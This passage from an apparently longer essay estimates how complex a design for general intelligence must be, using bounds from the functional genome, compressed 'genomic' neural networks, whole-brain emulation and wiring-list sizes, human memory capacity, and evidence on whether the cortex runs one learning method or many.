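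On the other hand, AI developers don't have to simulate an embryo. Much of the genome is for making living cells that feed, divide and repair themselves, and a programmer can skip this. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* gives the example of a circuit of thirty neurons that sends a wave of activity repeatedly around a loop. A simulation would have to reproduce the neurons and their connections, but a programmer who knows what the circuit does can write a sine function in one line. The genome is therefore a fairly firm limit on Kolmogorov complexity but only a rough guide to the length of a practical program.

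### Womb, childhood and culture

The blog post *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) objects to Kurzweil's idea of a brain "prior to" its interaction with the environment, arguing that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, depth perception needs input from both eyes, movement needs practice against gravity, and language needs exposure to speech or signing. The post concludes that experience adds information to the brain's basic design as well as to its memories, and sides more with Myers than with Kurzweil.

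This blurs the line between innate and learned, but it doesn't raise the limit on the starting program much. Children see very different things and still develop similar visual systems, so the details of what they see can't matter much for the basic design. A machine could get the same kind of input from a camera. In the inequality above, this input belongs to $e$, and the genome only has to specify how the brain uses it.

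A person could easily learn more information than the innate design contains. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so someone who retained one bit a second would have a billion bits, more than the functional genome contains. Culture supplies much of what people learn. Nobody inherits algebra or the ability to read French, and people who lived before the invention of writing had nearly the same genome as today's programmers.

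An AGI with a starting program of this length would therefore still need something like an education. Turing expected his child machine to need one. Human culture has adapted to human pupils, so a different kind of learner might get less from the same lessons. The "lifetime anchor" essay predicts that this would be a minor problem, and that videos, books and virtual environments would provide nearly all the necessary training, with comparatively little practice in the physical world at the end.

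The human example also gives limits on data and computing. The data are whatever a person can take in over 10^9 seconds, or about thirty years. The essay uses a median estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the brain, which makes 10^24 operations over that time. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second would complete them in less than twelve days. These figures leave out the computing that evolution used to find the design.

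### Networks with a small genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" can specify a network that works before it has any training of its own. They used a large neural network that performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a smaller "genomic" network that generates the large one's weights. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, and the genomic network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

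They trained the two networks together in a loop. In each round, they trained the large network briefly on the task, then trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights. The genomic network was too small to memorise the weights, so it could only approximate them. The large network started the next round from these approximate weights. For the handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times, then tested the large network with exactly the weights the genomic network had generated.

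| Task | Compression | Score without further training | Score of the fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on any of these tasks. For the first row, the genomic network had 1,973 parameters and the large network had 636,010. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, the score fell to chance, so the genomic network had learned more than the general distribution of weights. In the video game BeamRider, performance was still nearly perfect at about 3,500-fold compression. HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal learns to run, was harder, and the main result there used only 4.9-fold compression. The compressed cheetahs ran normally, while uncompressed ones often found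 odd solutions such as sliding on their backs. The compressed ones also adapted faster when gravity was 50% stronger.

The results for learning were mixed. A genomic network trained on handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights. One trained on photographs helped with learning house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, although it was 92 times smaller. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. On the photographs themselves, the compressed networks started ahead but learned no faster, improving along the same curve as networks that started from random weights.

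That last result limits what the experiments show about AGI, because a compact design needs a short description of a good learner, and these genomes mostly encoded skill at one task. The compression ratios are also high partly because the original networks were wasteful. Shuvaev and colleagues note that just removing connections can eliminate 90% of a network's parameters with minimal loss of accuracy. Even a factor of 3,500 is about 170 times smaller than the factor of 600,000 that Zador calculates for the brain. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method could go much further, because the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The storage needed does grow that slowly, but nobody has shown that such a small genome could specify a very large network with broad abilities.

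Other researchers have tried different kinds of compression. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a method from 2023 that replaces a table of $n \times n$ weights with the product of three smaller tables:

$$(n \times g)\cdot(g \times g)\cdot(g \times n).$$

The middle table contains the rules by which $g$ genes interact, and the outer two link the genes to the neurons. With 1,000 neurons and 30 genes, the rules take 900 numbers instead of a million. But the outer tables take another 60,000, and they grow with every neuron added. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reviews such methods, including some versions in which the genome encodes probabilities for the weights instead of exact values. This is closer to the noisy development that Mitchell and Cheney describe.

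The 2025 paper proposes that wiring plans based on cell type set up the connections within and between areas of the cortex, and that learning then refines those connections. Such plans could easily fit into a genome. A thousand cell types form a million ordered pairs, so storing each pair's chance of connecting in eight bits would take eight million bits. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the bottleneck to a modular network. It argues that evolution can duplicate a module and then adapt the copy to a new purpose. This takes few extra bits, since the copy requires only an instruction to repeat the first module and a list of changes.

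### Whether people could find such a design

At 320 bits per line, 600 million bits is about 1.9 million lines of code. By Carmack's count, the Chrome browser is more than ten times as long, so writing that much code would not be very hard, but knowing what to write would be. Blind search has no realistic chance of finding a program this long, and even evolution needed an enormous number of lives to produce the genome.

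Reading the finished genome has helped less than one might expect. According to Mitchell and Cheney, DNA directly encodes only how strongly molecules bind to it and to its products, and the animal's form depends on all these interactions together. A programmer who wanted to copy the brain's learning method would therefore not find it in one place in the genome. Kurzweil and Myers agreed that reading the genome won't reveal the design and that researchers have to study the brain itself.

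Zador goes further and argues that a machine needs a structure similar to a brain's to do what people do. He compares AI to an aeroplane, which flies faster than any bird but can't dive into water to catch a fish. Language models have weakened this argument since 2019, because they do many things that Zador considered far off at the time, and little of their architecture is modelled on the cortex. If quite different designs can also work, the genome may be a poor guide to which design is easiest to find.

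The "lifetime anchor" essay says that if the brain uses a learning method people can understand, it is plausible, meaning a probability above 25%, that less than ten years would pass between understanding the method and using it to train transformative AI on an industrial scale, and that the training could cost less than $10 million. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines gave only 5% weight to the idea that the computing a brain does in a human lifetime is a good guide to how much computing it takes to train such a system. One of her reasons was that rich companies could already have afforded that much computing and hadn't produced transformative AI. The essay replies that they couldn't run a method nobody had discovered.

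That reply is logically sound, but it assumes that such a method exists and that people can understand it. The genome argument can't confirm this. Nielsen suggests that most of his 125 million bits may only fine-tune minor details around a much smaller set of principles, but the same number of bits could hold thousands of separate mechanisms with no common principle.

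## Brain emulation as an upper limit on complexity

A fully developed brain gives a second upper limit, one that doesn't require simulating an embryo. Suppose engineers scanned an ordinary adult's brain and ran an accurate copy of its structure and dynamics on a computer (whole brain emulation). If the copy worked, it could learn whatever that person could learn, which would make it a generally intelligent program. The shortest such program therefore can't be longer than the copy.

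Engineers could write a brain emulation without a theory of intelligence. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), they would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They could know exactly how a piece of cortex is wired without knowing why. The same procedure would work whether the brain was one enormous kludge or ran on a single elegant principle, so emulation sets an upper limit on the complexity of general intelligence in either case.

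The limit rests on assumptions, which Sandberg and Bostrom list. Brain activity must be computable, or any uncomputable part must make no difference to behaviour. Emulation also needs "scale separation", meaning a level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering. Lasers have this property, because physicists can predict the behaviour of the light without following each atom, but turbulent fluids don't. If brains are like turbulence in this respect, an accurate emulation would have to model them down to the smallest scale. The program would still have a finite length, but probably nobody could run it.

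*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model an emulation if it produces a person's behaviour through the same internal causes, and a simulation if it only has to match the behaviour. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either remember or report that it couldn't.

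A copied adult brain contains both the starting program and the learned content, so it sets an upper limit on $K(p,w)$ rather than $K(p)$. The functional genome, at 600 million bits, sets a far smaller upper limit on the complexity of the starting program alone. But an emulation would be intelligent as soon as it was switched on, and people can estimate how much computing it would take.

### The size of a wiring list

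The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on a common estimate, 10^14 connections. Naming one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. A list that goes through the neurons in order only has to name the target of each connection, so the total is close to the one Zador calculated:

$$10^{14}\times 36 = 3.6\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

or about 450 terabytes. The connections also differ in strength. Sandberg and Bostrom cite geometrical arguments for three to five bits per synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another), which adds 40 to 60 terabytes.

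Some of this is easy to compress. The order in which a neuron's thousand or so targets are listed doesn't matter, and a code that ignores it saves about 8 of the 36 bits per target. If most targets were among the 100,000 nearest neurons, naming one of those would take only 17 bits, even before that saving.

Michael Nielsen's count in Neural Networks and Deep Learning is much higher, at about 7 × 10^16 bits. He allows ten floating-point numbers for each connection, or 640 bits at the usual double precision. The total is half a billion times his genetic figure of 125 million bits. He calls the ten-number description coarse, but it takes about sixteen times as much space as recording only each connection's target and strength.

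Sandberg and Bostrom collected a dozen other estimates of the brain's memory, some of which appear here beside the two above.

| Assumptions | Bits | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 synapses, one bit each | 10^13 | 1.25 |
| 10^14 connections, target names only | 3.6 × 10^15 | 450 |
| 10^13 synapses, with 34-bit names and 8 bits of state | 5 × 10^15 (uncompressed) | 625 |
| 10^14 connections, ten floating-point numbers each | 7 × 10^16 | 8,750 |
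| 10^15 neuron compartments, 14 bytes each | 1.1 × 10^17 | 14,000 |

The third row looks too high, since 42 bits for each of 10^13 synapses comes to only 4 × 10^14. The last row corrects the roadmap's figure of 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which is probably a slip, since it is the result of multiplying by the number of neurons twice. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that another estimate in the collection, 10^8432 bits, is far more than physics allows any object of the brain's size to hold.

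Most of the variation among the plausible figures comes from the number of connections and how much state each one needs. The number of neurons has much less effect on the length of each neuron's name, since ten times as many neurons add only 3.3 bits. The raw scan would be larger than any of these descriptions, but nearly all of its data would be discarded when the neurons were traced. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data, more than four million times the size of the wiring list.

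### How much a person remembers

The wiring list is about six million times as long as the functional genome. Learning has to account for some of the difference, and the senses could supply enough raw data. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human senses take in about 10^9 bits a second. At that rate, a person receives as many bits in about six weeks as the wiring list contains.

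People remember very little of the information they take in. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimated that an adult's long-term memory holds around 10^9 bits, and *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and then took a test minutes or days later. The tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so even a vague memory could raise the score. In many experiments, a second group took the same test without seeing or hearing the material, which showed how much people could guess. If the second group gets a yes-or-no question right half the time and the first group always gets it right, the first group has retained one bit.

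Landauer divided the amount people retained by the time they spent studying and got about two bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, seventy years of sixteen-hour days would come to about 3 × 10^9 bits if nothing were forgotten. Sandberg and Bostrom list Landauer's lifetime totals as 1.5 × 10^9 bits, or 10^9 after losses. By coincidence, Turing also expected a successful player of the imitation game to need 10^9 binary digits of storage.

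Zheng and Meister used behaviour to estimate how fast people process information. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. At one bit per character of English, that is 10 bits a second. They found similar rates in other activities. One speedcuber inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at just under 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second. Their estimates for some tasks are higher, at 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and up to 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of 10 bits a second is accurate only to within a factor of about five.

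A person who took in 10 bits a second for thirty years and retained all of it would have 10^10 bits, or about 1.25 gigabytes. That is 1/360,000 the size of the wiring list.

### Objections to the low estimates

These measurements leave out a lot of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Merkle notes that Landauer didn't measure how much a person learns in order to ride a bicycle. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the 10 bits count only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so hitting a key slightly harder adds nothing to the count, although the brain still has to control the finger.

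Zheng and Meister reply to the objection about unconscious learning with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised itself. Even if the cortex adapted perfectly, the change would amount to only $\log_2(180/40)$, or about two bits. This is a good answer for simple statistics such as the directions of edges, but it is much less convincing for what adults know about how thousands of kinds of object look, which can't be summed up in one range of angles.

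Zheng and Meister also consider photographic memory. One woman reportedly fused two random-dot images into a three-dimensional picture after seeing them on different days, which would require her to absorb about 100 bits a second. They doubt the report because no supporting studies have appeared since 1970.

More fundamentally, a slow output doesn't imply a small store of knowledge. A chess player's move carries perhaps five bits and may take several minutes, but choosing it well can draw on decades of study. The figure of one bit per character applies to somebody who already knows English. A child who can't yet predict the next letter gets more information from each one, though at most about 4.8 bits with 26 letters and a space. Landauer's method suits the question better because it measures what people retain.

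The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate, however. If people retained 1,000 bits a second, a hundred times Zheng and Meister's figure, they would have 10^12 bits after thirty years. The wiring list would still be 3,600 times as long.

### Chance and redundancy

Chance during development could easily account for much of the rest. If a neuron connects to about a thousand random cells of one type within a millimetre, recording which cells it connected to takes many bits per connection. But a program can make its own random choices, so it needs those bits only to copy a particular individual's brain.

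Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar distinction in their criteria for success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do, while an "individual" emulation also retains most of one person's memories and skills. AGI needs only the generic kind. Researchers can begin to measure how much wiring is shared across a species and how much is individual by comparing maps of small animals' brains. They have about ten wiring maps of the worm *C. elegans* and several of the fruit fly. Differences between maps of the same species must come from chance, experience, genetic variation or mistakes in the maps.

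The brain may also use far more hardware than the information in it requires. Theoretical models of associative memory store slightly under one bit per synapse, so 10^14 synapses could hold nearly 10^14 bits, about 100,000 times Landauer's estimate. Landauer speculated that this surplus lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively. Zheng and Meister note that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, roughly the information rate of a whole person's behavior, and they see no good explanation for why brain regions that process so little information need so many neurons.

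Adding the functional genome to these estimates of learned content gives between 1.6 billion and about 11 billion bits, or 200 megabytes to 1.3 gigabytes. This range is a guess at how much of the wiring list matters, so it doesn't set an upper limit as emulation does. Nobody knows how to separate the useful bits from the accidental ones. A program that stored only the useful bits might also be too slow, since some of the brain's structure probably spares it from recomputing things.

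### Levels of detail

Everything so far assumes that a model of neurons and their connections is detailed enough. Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail, most of which add something to the previous one. Their figures for storage and computing are order-of-magnitude estimates for a human brain running in real time.

| Level | What the model contains | Terabytes | Operations per second |
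|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | unknown | unknown |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | unknown |
| 3 | Groups of neurons and their average activity | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Single neurons that fire, with changing synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^6 | 10^25 |
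| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where those complexes are inside the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | unknown | unknown |

Level 4 assumes 10^15 connections at eight bytes each, so it needs about eighteen times as much storage as the 450-terabyte wiring list. At the workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants expected emulation to require a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about high-level models, and two others thought emulation might need level 8 or 9, at least at first.

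The levels nearer the top need less data but more understanding. The links at level 2 take only 30 megabytes, less than the functional genome, but someone would also have to know what each region computes. At level 10, the rules are ordinary mechanics and the amount of data is enormous. A compact design would belong near the top of the table, where theory has replaced nearly all the measurement.

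Levels 5 to 10 would also make the limit on complexity far looser, though much of the extra data would probably be noise. Molecules in a cell are constantly colliding, for example, so a program could presumably start most of them in random positions and still produce a working mind.

### Emulation research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have complete wiring maps (connectomes) only for small animals. The 2024 map of an adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, according to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026). Scientists made it by photographing thousands of very thin slices of the brain with an electron microscope and tracing the neurons from slice to slice. Identifying one neuron among 140,000 takes about 17 bits, so listing the target of each connection would take about 850 million bits, more than the functional part of the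 human genome.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model, also in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total reaches a threshold, which puts the model at roughly level 4. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses, and its sign depends on whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits others. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar or water, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. The rules for updating such a model would fit on a page, and nearly all its length is data from the microscope.

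In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected this model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for the new part, the link to the body. Events in the virtual world, such as touching food or getting dust on the antennae, become electric currents in particular sensory neurons. Activity then spreads through the wiring, and a few output neurons control the body. Two steer, one sets the forward speed and another extends the mouthparts. The cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. The simulated fly can walk, groom itself and drink from a bowl.

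The company called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. But the scan covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the motor neurons in the rest of the body. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains that the system instead connects brain signals to the body model's own movement patterns. The simulated brain's connections never change with experience, so the fly can't form long-term memories. Its visual input comes from a second model, which Eon's team admits is still in development.

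Futurism puts the accuracy of the 2024 brain model at 95%, while Cuarto Poder gives 91% for the fly with a body. The 2024 study was about feeding and grooming circuits, so neither figure measures how much of a fly's full behavior the model reproduces. The lack of plasticity (the ability of connections to change) matters most here, because a human brain emulation with fixed connections couldn't learn new skills and wouldn't qualify as AGI.

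Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a copied brain is working, because a flexible enough network between the brain and the body can supply the skill that the brain lacks. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm to the body of a fly, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, though a worm has no legs, and they call it "biologically meaningless".

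The same problem affects many videos of fly brains apparently playing video games, which people posted after the release of a newer map covering a male fly's whole central nervous system. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one track and didn't work on others. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

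Mammals are much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is around 0.2% of the brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of those neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and 104 of its neurons have been fully proofread.

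Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2008. Researchers have run simplified simulations approaching human scale on large clusters of graphics processors, though without real human wiring, which no one has mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the connections between processors to be the main hardware problems in emulating mammal brains. A bigger problem is that researchers can't yet infer what a neuron does from its structure. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires. Recording living neurons would help, but the most anyone has recorded at once with single-cell resolution is about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in *C. elegans*.

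### Copying instead of designing

Emulation would get the program by measuring a brain instead of searching for it. Blind search could never find a program of 10^15 bits, but the work of scanning a brain grows only roughly in proportion to the amount of tissue. We can therefore obtain a very long program if there is a working copy to scan, so AGI could need millions of parts without anyone having to invent each one.

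Reading it would still be extremely expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take twenty electron microscopes about five years, and human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. Software has since reduced the errors that proofreaders have to fix, and recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 for the first worm map. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a fish larva.

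The website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) found a significant chance of success before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all. Eon's plan to emulate a mouse within two years of its announcement looks very optimistic compared with the Wellcome Trust's five-year timeline for the imaging alone.

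Past projects are another reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union later put roughly €1 billion into the Human Brain Project, which had related goals. The introduction to the State of Brain Emulation Report credits this work with useful tools and data, but says several of the original goals proved harder than expected. Work on the worm gives an even clearer reason for caution. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, and forty years later they have models of particular behaviours but no convincing copy of the whole animal.

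The history of the worm also weakens the claim that emulation needs no theory. Engineers need a theory of how neurons work to know what to measure and which details they can ignore, though they don't need a theory of intelligence. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can both map the wiring and record the activity, and then applying this to larger brains. If every cell type needs its own rules, the work would take longer, but the rules would take up little space compared with the wiring list.

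*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* asks whether emulations could arrive in time to reduce the risks of the first AGI, for instance by copying trusted human thinkers. Given the forecasts above, they would probably come too late unless AGI takes decades or AI speeds up scanning considerably.

A working emulation could still help settle how simple intelligence is. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a model at the highest possible resolution and then removing detail until its behaviour noticeably changes. Researchers could also simplify the wiring, for example by replacing measured connections with random ones with the same statistics. Every replacement that left the emulation as intelligent as before would lower the upper limit on how complex a design for intelligence needs to be.

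## Whether the brain runs one learning method or many special ones

The functional part of the human genome limits the brain's innate design to about 600 million bits, but nobody knows what most of those bits do. They could describe thousands of separate mechanisms, or one learning method and many details about cells. If the brain relies mainly on one short method, that would be good evidence that a compact design can be practical, because brains work with limited computing power. Finding that it relies on many special mechanisms would be weaker evidence against a compact design, since a simpler design that evolution never found might also work.

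### The case for many mechanisms

In the 1970s and 1980s, Marvin Minsky developed his "Society of Mind" theory, which describes intelligence as the product of many simple and very different processes, or "agents". "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Neural Networks and Deep Learning. He later appealed to anatomy, arguing that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which contribute to different mental activities.

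Anatomists have since found more variety. The traditional count is 52 areas in each half of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. In 2016, Matthew Glasser and colleagues published a map with 180 areas in each half, and a 2023 atlas by Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorts the cells of the human brain into more than 3,000 types.

But a short rule can generate a lot of variety. Suppose all 180 areas share one basic circuit, and each needs twenty settings of its own at eight bits each. The settings would take 28,800 bits, or about 90 lines of code. If each area needed its own thousand-line mechanism, the total would be 57.6 million bits. Either design would fit into the genome, so we can't decide between them by counting areas. The cell types could take more information. For 3,000 types, a table of the chance that each pair connects would take 72 million bits, though many of these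 types never come into contact.

Another argument for special mechanisms is that people in every known culture have music, dance, swear words, pronouns and a taboo against incest between mother and son, and that many abilities depend on similar places in everyone's brain. Michael Nielsen describes this evidence in his textbook but doesn't find it compelling, because different regions may still follow common principles. One would also expect similar locations if the brain used one general learning method. The nerves from the eyes arrive at the same part of every brain, so that part would learn to see even if it started out like the rest.

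John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) that there is no general method to discover. He proposed as a law that a program that makes someone intelligent about one thing makes them stupid about others. He reasoned that a brain is tiny compared with the world, so evolution favoured small tricks that work well because they ignore nearly everything. On this view, intelligence grows by adding "idiot savants", programs that are each good at one subject, such as spatial relations, contagion or other people's expressions.

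Tooby's law is plausible for finished skills but less convincing for the method that produces them. A method that learns chess from games and cookery from recipes can store the two skills separately, so neither has to make the other worse. Every learning method has biases, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply, but a bias towards structured problems does little harm in a structured world.

He also recognised that the savants have to work together. The brain has to determine when each program, or combination of programs, does more good than harm, and translate between their different kinds of data. Tooby once climbed halfway up a cliff in the Sierra and found that his terror of falling conflicted with his need to reach safety. Twenty programs can be combined in about a million ways, so if every combination needed its own instruction, the instructions could easily take up more space than the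 programs. But a general rule might be enough. Solomonoff's weighted vote, for example, favours whichever programs have predicted well so far, and the rule is as short for a billion programs as for twenty. It wouldn't translate between data formats, though, and a climber in danger has little time to learn the weights.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew on Tooby's work and described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He divided the mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He compared its subsystems to organs such as the heart, whose loss stops the whole body rather than just making it less efficient.

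Yudkowsky blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain all of intelligence. He said researchers tried one idea at a time and discarded it when it wasn't the whole answer. His example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify themselves. Yudkowsky considered its results unprecedented, but later projects hardly reused its ideas, and apparently even Lenat's own next project didn't.

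The organ analogy is weak evidence for a long design. A ten-line program also stops working if someone deletes a line, so parts that depend on each other needn't be numerous. People who are blind from birth or who can't recognise faces are still generally intelligent, which suggests that some of the brain's special parts are optional. Yudkowsky himself mentions evidence that the brain's machinery for recognising faces also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise, which would make it less specialised than it looks.

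Yudkowsky's view is also less extreme than Minsky's slogan. Evolution has no foresight, so complicated animals had to evolve before general intelligence could arise by accident. Yudkowsky expected human designers to start with primitive versions of the right subsystems and let the resulting AI help build the rest. He still thought even this starting point might need "a tremendous amount of functional complexity".

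### The uniform cortex

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that the cortex has much the same layered structure throughout. In 1978 he proposed that every part of it performs the same basic operation, and that an area's role depends on what it is connected to. The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* builds on this idea and proposes that people learn all their significant mental algorithms. In this view, the brain's innate parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture, and a small library of simple circuits.

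The essay points out that a brain area's size has little to do with the length of its description. By its estimate, the main visual area has 200 million neurons, but development can build such an area by repeating one small pattern.

Two of the essay's other arguments are weaker. One is that evolution favors short designs because each extra bit of DNA uses energy whenever a cell divides. But about nine-tenths of human DNA appears to do nothing useful, so the pressure to remove bits can't be very strong. The other is that many learning algorithms, when trained on suitable sensory data, develop features like those in the cortex. The essay calls this "a computational proof" that the brain has one learning algorithm. But if many algorithms produce the same features, finding those features in two brain areas doesn't show that both use the same algorithm.

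### The rewired ferrets

The best-known evidence for a uniform cortex comes from newborn ferrets. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) describe redirecting visual signals to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. One day after birth, they destroyed the superior colliculus, where some nerve fibres from the eyes normally end. They also removed the usual inputs to the auditory thalamus, the relay that passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the relay. The researchers left the connections between the relay and the cortex alone, so the main change for the auditory cortex was the pattern of signals it received.

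When the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them striped patterns at different angles and recorded which parts of the cortex responded. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle. Neighbouring neurons respond best to similar angles, and neurons tuned to different angles are arranged around certain points like the vanes of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex had developed a similar arrangement.

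| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to stripes | yes | yes | none detected |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | – |
| Patches of cells linked to one injected spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Regularity of long-range connections | highest | intermediate | lowest |

Individual neurons in the rewired cortex were about as selective for angle as those in the visual cortex, but the map was less orderly. The long-range connections within the cortex had also changed, spreading in the direction typical of visual cortex, at right angles to the normal auditory pattern. The samples were small, with maps from four rewired ferrets and three normal ones.

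Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur tested the ferrets' behaviour, because a neuron that responds to stripes doesn't prove that the animal sees. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the method. The researchers rewired only one half of the brain and trained each ferret to go left when it saw a light with the normal half and right when it heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired half. A ferret that experienced the light as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left.

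The researchers then showed that the ferrets were using the rewired auditory cortex to respond to light. When they destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, the ferrets still responded to light. When they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped responding to light on that side but could still detect sounds.

These tests were not very demanding, because a ferret can pass the main one just by noticing a light. The rewired ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, but their vision was less sharp than normal. In a similar experiment, some hamsters learned to tell striped patterns apart even though surgeons had removed their visual cortex. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* accepts the objection that the ferrets' degraded vision shouldn't count as the same ability as normal vision. According to Georgia State University, where Pallas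 later had her laboratory, Yuting Mao found that visual input also impaired the rewired cortex's remaining auditory function.

The auditory cortex may not explain all of the poor vision. Most of the fibres that reached it came from a different type of retinal cell than the type that supplies the normal visual cortex, and the surgery was crude. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur said that the rewired circuits were less well organised than normal ones, and that the environment's effect, though enormous, depends on a basic genetic program. He didn't regard the result as evidence that the cortex starts out blank.

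### How freely the cortex can change its job

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that no part of the cortex ever takes on a truly new function, even early in life. They accept that the ferrets' auditory cortex received a new input and formed a new map. But the main behavioural test required the ferrets only to detect a signal, which any sensory area might be able to do, and nothing showed that they used the new map. The visual and auditory areas also have similar basic architecture, and Makin and Krakauer leave open whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which lacks it.

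They find the same pattern in cases without rewiring surgery. Each whisker of a mouse has its own small patch of cortex. When researchers destroyed one patch, neurons in the neighbouring patches did not switch to its whisker. Some had responded to that whisker before the injury, and their responses grew stronger after the researchers plucked all the other whiskers.

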